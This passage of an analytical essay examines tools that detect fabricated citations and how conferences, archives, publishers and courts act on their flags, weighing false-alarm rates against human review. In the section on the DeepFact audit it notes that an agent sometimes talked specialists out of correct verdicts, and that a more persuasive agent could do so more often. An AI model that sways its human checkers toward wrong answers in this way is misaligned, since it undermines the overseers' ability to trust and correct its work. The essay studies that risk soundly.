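A pass is much more reliable than a flag. In the same example, CiteAudit would pass about 9,450 references, of which only 2 would be fabricated. A person could reasonably check only the 551 flags if the only question is whether the works exist.

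The false alarms add up quickly for a single paper. Suppose a paper has 40 references, all of them good, and the checker's errors are independent. The chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 149/2,889)⁴⁰ ≈ 88%.

A conference that rejected every paper with at least one flag would reject nearly all its sound papers. If it required five flags, it would still reject about 5% of the sound papers, and it would miss most papers with fabricated references, since the *Lancet* audit found only one or two such references in most affected papers.

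If a second checker had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, requiring both to agree would leave 35 fabricated references and 26 good ones flagged, so 57% of the flags would be right. But a workshop paper that one database lacks is often missing from others too, so two checkers that search similar databases will share many false alarms, and the gain would be smaller.

### What happened to ICLR's flags

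In practice, the rate of flags at a conference can be much lower than this. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. That is 1.3%, so GPTZero wrongly flagged at most about 1.3% of the genuine references. Yet in Shi and colleagues' real-world test, it flagged 47% of the genuine references. The company may have changed its product or set a higher bar for the conference. A published error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a particular job.

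A rate of 1.3% still leaves many false alarms. If fabricated references were as common in ICLR submissions as on arXiv, at most about 30% of GPTZero's flags could have been correct, even if it had caught every fabricated reference.

The confirmed cases suggest a lower figure. The ICLR chairs told *Nature* that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. Li and colleagues tested their tool, CiteTracer, on 807 fabricated references from 647 papers that ICLR had rejected. If those are all the confirmed cases, and the 9,000 flags are the ones the conference reviewed, then only about 9% of the flagged references were fabricated, but about 65% of the flagged papers contained at least one. If the chairs had acted on the flags alone, they would have wrongly rejected roughly 350 papers. These figures come from different sources and may not match exactly, so they only roughly indicate how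 much human review helped.

### Do people do better?

Human review helps only if the reviewers check the references. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. They may never have tried to look up the references, so this is better evidence of how reviewers behave in practice than of how well they could spot fabrications if they checked.

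Authors can miss fabricated references for a similar reason. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, describes how Maxim Topaz came to lead the *Lancet* audit. Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare, had used AI tools to polish a paper's grammar and formatting. A few weeks after he submitted it, the journal asked about a reference to a source that didn't exist. One of the tools had inserted it. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove. He still missed the reference because he had no reason to suspect that a tool for polishing text had added one. An automatic check of the final version could have alerted him before the journal did.

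People who check whether a work exists can usually settle the question. *Nature*'s reporters reached a conclusion on 87 of the 100 suspicious publications they examined. Judging whether a claim is true is harder, even for specialists, as Huang and colleagues found when they built the test set for DeepFact-Eval, their agent that searches the wider literature.

The human checkers were PhD-level specialists recruited from fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Deep research systems wrote reports on the questions, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, then judged about 40 sentences from each.

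About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by changing a real sentence from a report, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists knew that the sentences included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% of the tests right.

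The specialists scored 60.8% on a final test set in which 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, so most of their mistakes were false claims they accepted. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the specialists judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones. With the same error rates on the set's other sentences, 27% of which were unsupported, they would have scored 87%. The 60.8% therefore does not estimate how often a specialist is right about an ordinary sentence, but it does show that a report can contain many errors that a specialist will miss.

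### Reviewing an agent's evidence

Huang and colleagues then tried having the specialists review an agent's work. They call the procedure "audit-then-score", and it treats the answer key as something that people can correct:

1. Experts judge the claims and record their reasons. These verdicts form the first version of the answer key.
2. An agent checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it must submit its verdict with evidence and reasons.
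3. An auditor compares the agent's case with the reasons in the key, and changes the key only if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised key.

The specialists did this with three agents in turn, each stronger than the last. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 85%, and then to 90.9%.

The paper also reports how verdicts changed after the specialists saw an agent's evidence. Its percentages match the first round of auditing, and the table gives them as counts.

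| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The agent alone was right about 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%. The specialists were right about 87 on their own and 115 after the audit. Together they did better than either did separately, because the specialists accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones.

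The table also shows two ways the procedure can fail. In 4 of the 23 cases where the specialist was right and the agent was wrong, the agent persuaded the specialist to give up the right answer. A more persuasive agent could do this more often without being more accurate. In another 16 cases both were wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. The method can't catch a mistake that the agent and the specialist share, because an audit begins only when they disagree.

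The agent also helps write the answer key that the researchers use to grade it. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated updates can fit the key to the agents' reasoning style or search habits. They plan to have experts re-examine the key whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. They also tried a stricter rule that required both a human and an agent auditor to approve each change. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second round of auditing but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so the rule apparently blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

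The experts reviewed the agents' evidence faster than they checked claims from scratch. The initial judgments took 65.5% of their time on the test set, for 621 claims. The first audit took 21.1%, for 361 claims, or a little over half as much time per claim. In the later audits, a claim took about 30% as long as it had at first. The experts were by then familiar with the reports, so the agents' evidence doesn't explain all of the time saved.

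Skipping a quarter of the disagreements saved time and lowered accuracy slightly. When the researchers simulated auditing a random 75% of them, accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for auditing all of them. With only 25% audited, accuracy was 76.2%.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the human auditors with agents. In every pairing, the audited verdicts were more accurate than the reviewed agent's original verdicts. The researchers now plan to have agents do most of the audits and to bring in experts periodically. People would then have no part in most individual verdicts but would still be responsible for checking the system. However, auditing worked about equally well whether the stronger agent reviewed the weaker one or the reverse, which the researchers take as a sign that the available evidence limits the result. An agent auditor choosing between two arguments can't correct an error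 if neither contains the evidence needed.

### Who decides at conferences and archives

Several institutions already use automatic flags, but they leave the decision to people when they penalise fabricated references.

| Institution | What starts a case | Who decides | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | An automated search | Area chairs, then programme chairs | Rejection, with a right of appeal |
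| ACL 2026 | An automated system | Senior area chairs and programme chairs | Rejection after acceptance |
| EACL 2027 | GPTZero | Area, senior area or programme chairs | Rejection and exclusion from two years' conferences |
| arXiv | Evidence found by a moderator | A section chair | A one-year ban |

In 2026, ICLR used a system to compare the references in its 19,525 valid submissions with several databases and web search results. Because the system had a "significant false positive rate", area chairs reviewed its flags, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal.

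ICLR took a similar approach to machine-written text. It announced during the review period that it would use detection tools to select papers for a closer look, and would act only if a chair found concrete evidence such as a false claim or a hallucinated reference.

ACL acted much later in the process. It rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after finding that they cited nonexistent works. The programme chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. The conference later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. One of the chairs, David Jurgens, developed HalRef, the tool with the most false alarms in Badalova and Mayr's test. ACL doesn't name the system it used, but if it was HalRef, the human review was essential.

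EACL, the conference of ACL's European chapter, has a stricter rule for 2027. One "unverifiable" reference may be enough for rejection, and all the paper's authors may be barred from committing papers to the conference in 2027 and 2028. In *Nature*'s check, 13 publications had references that the reporters could neither confirm nor rule out. Their authors could be punished under a rule like EACL's, but not under one that covered only nonexistent works. Co-authors who had nothing to do with the reference list could also be barred for both years.

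The preprint archive arXiv can ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Tay says that after the ban, they can post a paper only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it. According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it. A chatbot's note that the author forgot to delete is easy to show to anyone. A fabricated reference can also meet the standard if someone has looked in the journal where it should be, but a failed database search alone is not enough.

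NeurIPS has come closer to letting a machine decide, although not about citations. For its 2026 position paper track, it used Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, to enforce its policy on AI use. After analysing the detector's reliability, it decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) and to request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. A citation checker should be easier to challenge than a text detector, because an author can answer a false flag by producing the cited paper, while proving who wrote a paragraph is much harder.

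### What publishers do with a confirmed fabrication

Even when a person has confirmed that a reference is fabricated, publishers respond differently. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and doesn't allow the authors to resubmit. She uses plagiarism software to find suspicious references, then checks them manually.

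The reason for the error can change the outcome. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told *Nature* that some authors could document that a translation tool had caused the problem and show that the rest of the paper was reliable. The publisher corrects such papers. The dental journal that published a false reference to Guillaume Cabanac's work also corrected the reference to cite the real preprint. The authors said that the error came from a model's suggestion and didn't affect their conclusions.

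A citation checker can't determine intent. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that research misconduct includes an element of intent, and that institutions, not journals, judge it. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, propose treating references to nonexistent works as misconduct when the references serve as data, as in a literature review whose findings depend on them. To apply that rule, someone has to read the paper and decide what role the references play.

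### Legal citations

Courts face the same problem. Bove cites legal analyst Damien Charlotin's catalogue of 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content. When Charlotin began the project about a year earlier, two or three cases appeared each month. By May 2026, about five appeared each day.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, an open-source tool that extracts case law citations from a court filing and checks whether each case exists and whether it supports the text. The tool runs on Mellea, an IBM framework in which developers write rules for a model's output as ordinary code. If the output breaks a rule, the framework makes the model try again.

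The team tested the tool on 26 public court filings that contained falsified citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether a lawyer could rely on the tool's verdicts. The retries don't show this either, because a model's output can satisfy every rule and still rest on a misreading of the case.

The tool takes eight minutes, so a lawyer could run it before filing and then read the cases it flags. A false alarm would waste some of the lawyer's time. But if a court relied on the same false alarm without looking up the case, it might accuse a lawyer of inventing a judgment that exists.

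### Automatic rejection or a list for people

People who want severe penalties argue that one fabricated reference undermines the whole paper. When Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban, he said that if authors clearly haven't checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*). Topaz emphasises the harm to readers. Clinical guidelines rely on reviews, which rely on individual studies, so a fictional study can eventually affect how doctors treat patients.

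The economist Jim Miller thinks such penalties are too harsh. He told Times Higher Education (*Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*) that a generated reference deserves "a speeding ticket" and not "the death penalty", because it doesn't show that the person who included it is a failed or deceptive scholar. Other academics attacked him fiercely on social media for this view. NeurIPS was also lenient about the fabricated references in its 2025 papers. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) questions that leniency and asks what one hallucinated reference reveals about the rest of a paper.

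Whether a machine may impose a penalty is a separate question from how severe the penalty should be. The best argument for automatic rejection is that it would save work. If about 1,000 ICLR papers needed at least three reviewers each, the conference had to arrange some 3,000 extra checks, mostly by people already managing the review of other papers. Fixed rules would also treat all authors alike, and an author with a genuine source could often clear a false flag by sending a link.

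But the savings depend on false alarms being rare or doing little harm. In the example based on arXiv's rate, CiteAudit raised about 14 false alarms for each fabricated reference it caught. Acting on every flag would make sense only if missing one fabricated reference did more harm than 14 wrongful penalties. That might be true if the penalty is a request for a link, but it is unlikely if the penalty is a year's ban.

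False alarms would also affect authors who cite regional journals, books or works in languages other than English more often than authors who cite well-indexed papers in English. An appeal process helps, but it makes those authors do extra work to prove they did nothing wrong, perhaps after a deadline has passed.

Automatic flags are more useful if they go to the authors before anyone considers a penalty. In the example, 250 papers with 40 references each produce 551 flags among 10,000 references, or about two per paper. At five minutes per reference, an author would spend about 11 minutes checking the flagged ones, compared with more than three hours for all 40. The submission system could ask for a link, a scan or a correction and accept the paper once the author has responded, so no one would need to decide whether the author had been careless or dishonest.

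Authors could dismiss flags without looking, and a dishonest author could supply a false link. A conference would still need people to review the references that remain in doubt. But those reviewers would have far fewer references to check, and an author who had insisted that a nonexistent paper was real would find it harder to call the error an oversight.

For claims, the list should include the agent's evidence, because a specialist who sees only the sentence may miss the error. It should also include some claims that the agent passed. Otherwise the person will never see the mistakes the agent didn't flag. The DeepFact audits corrected none of the errors that the specialist and the agent shared.
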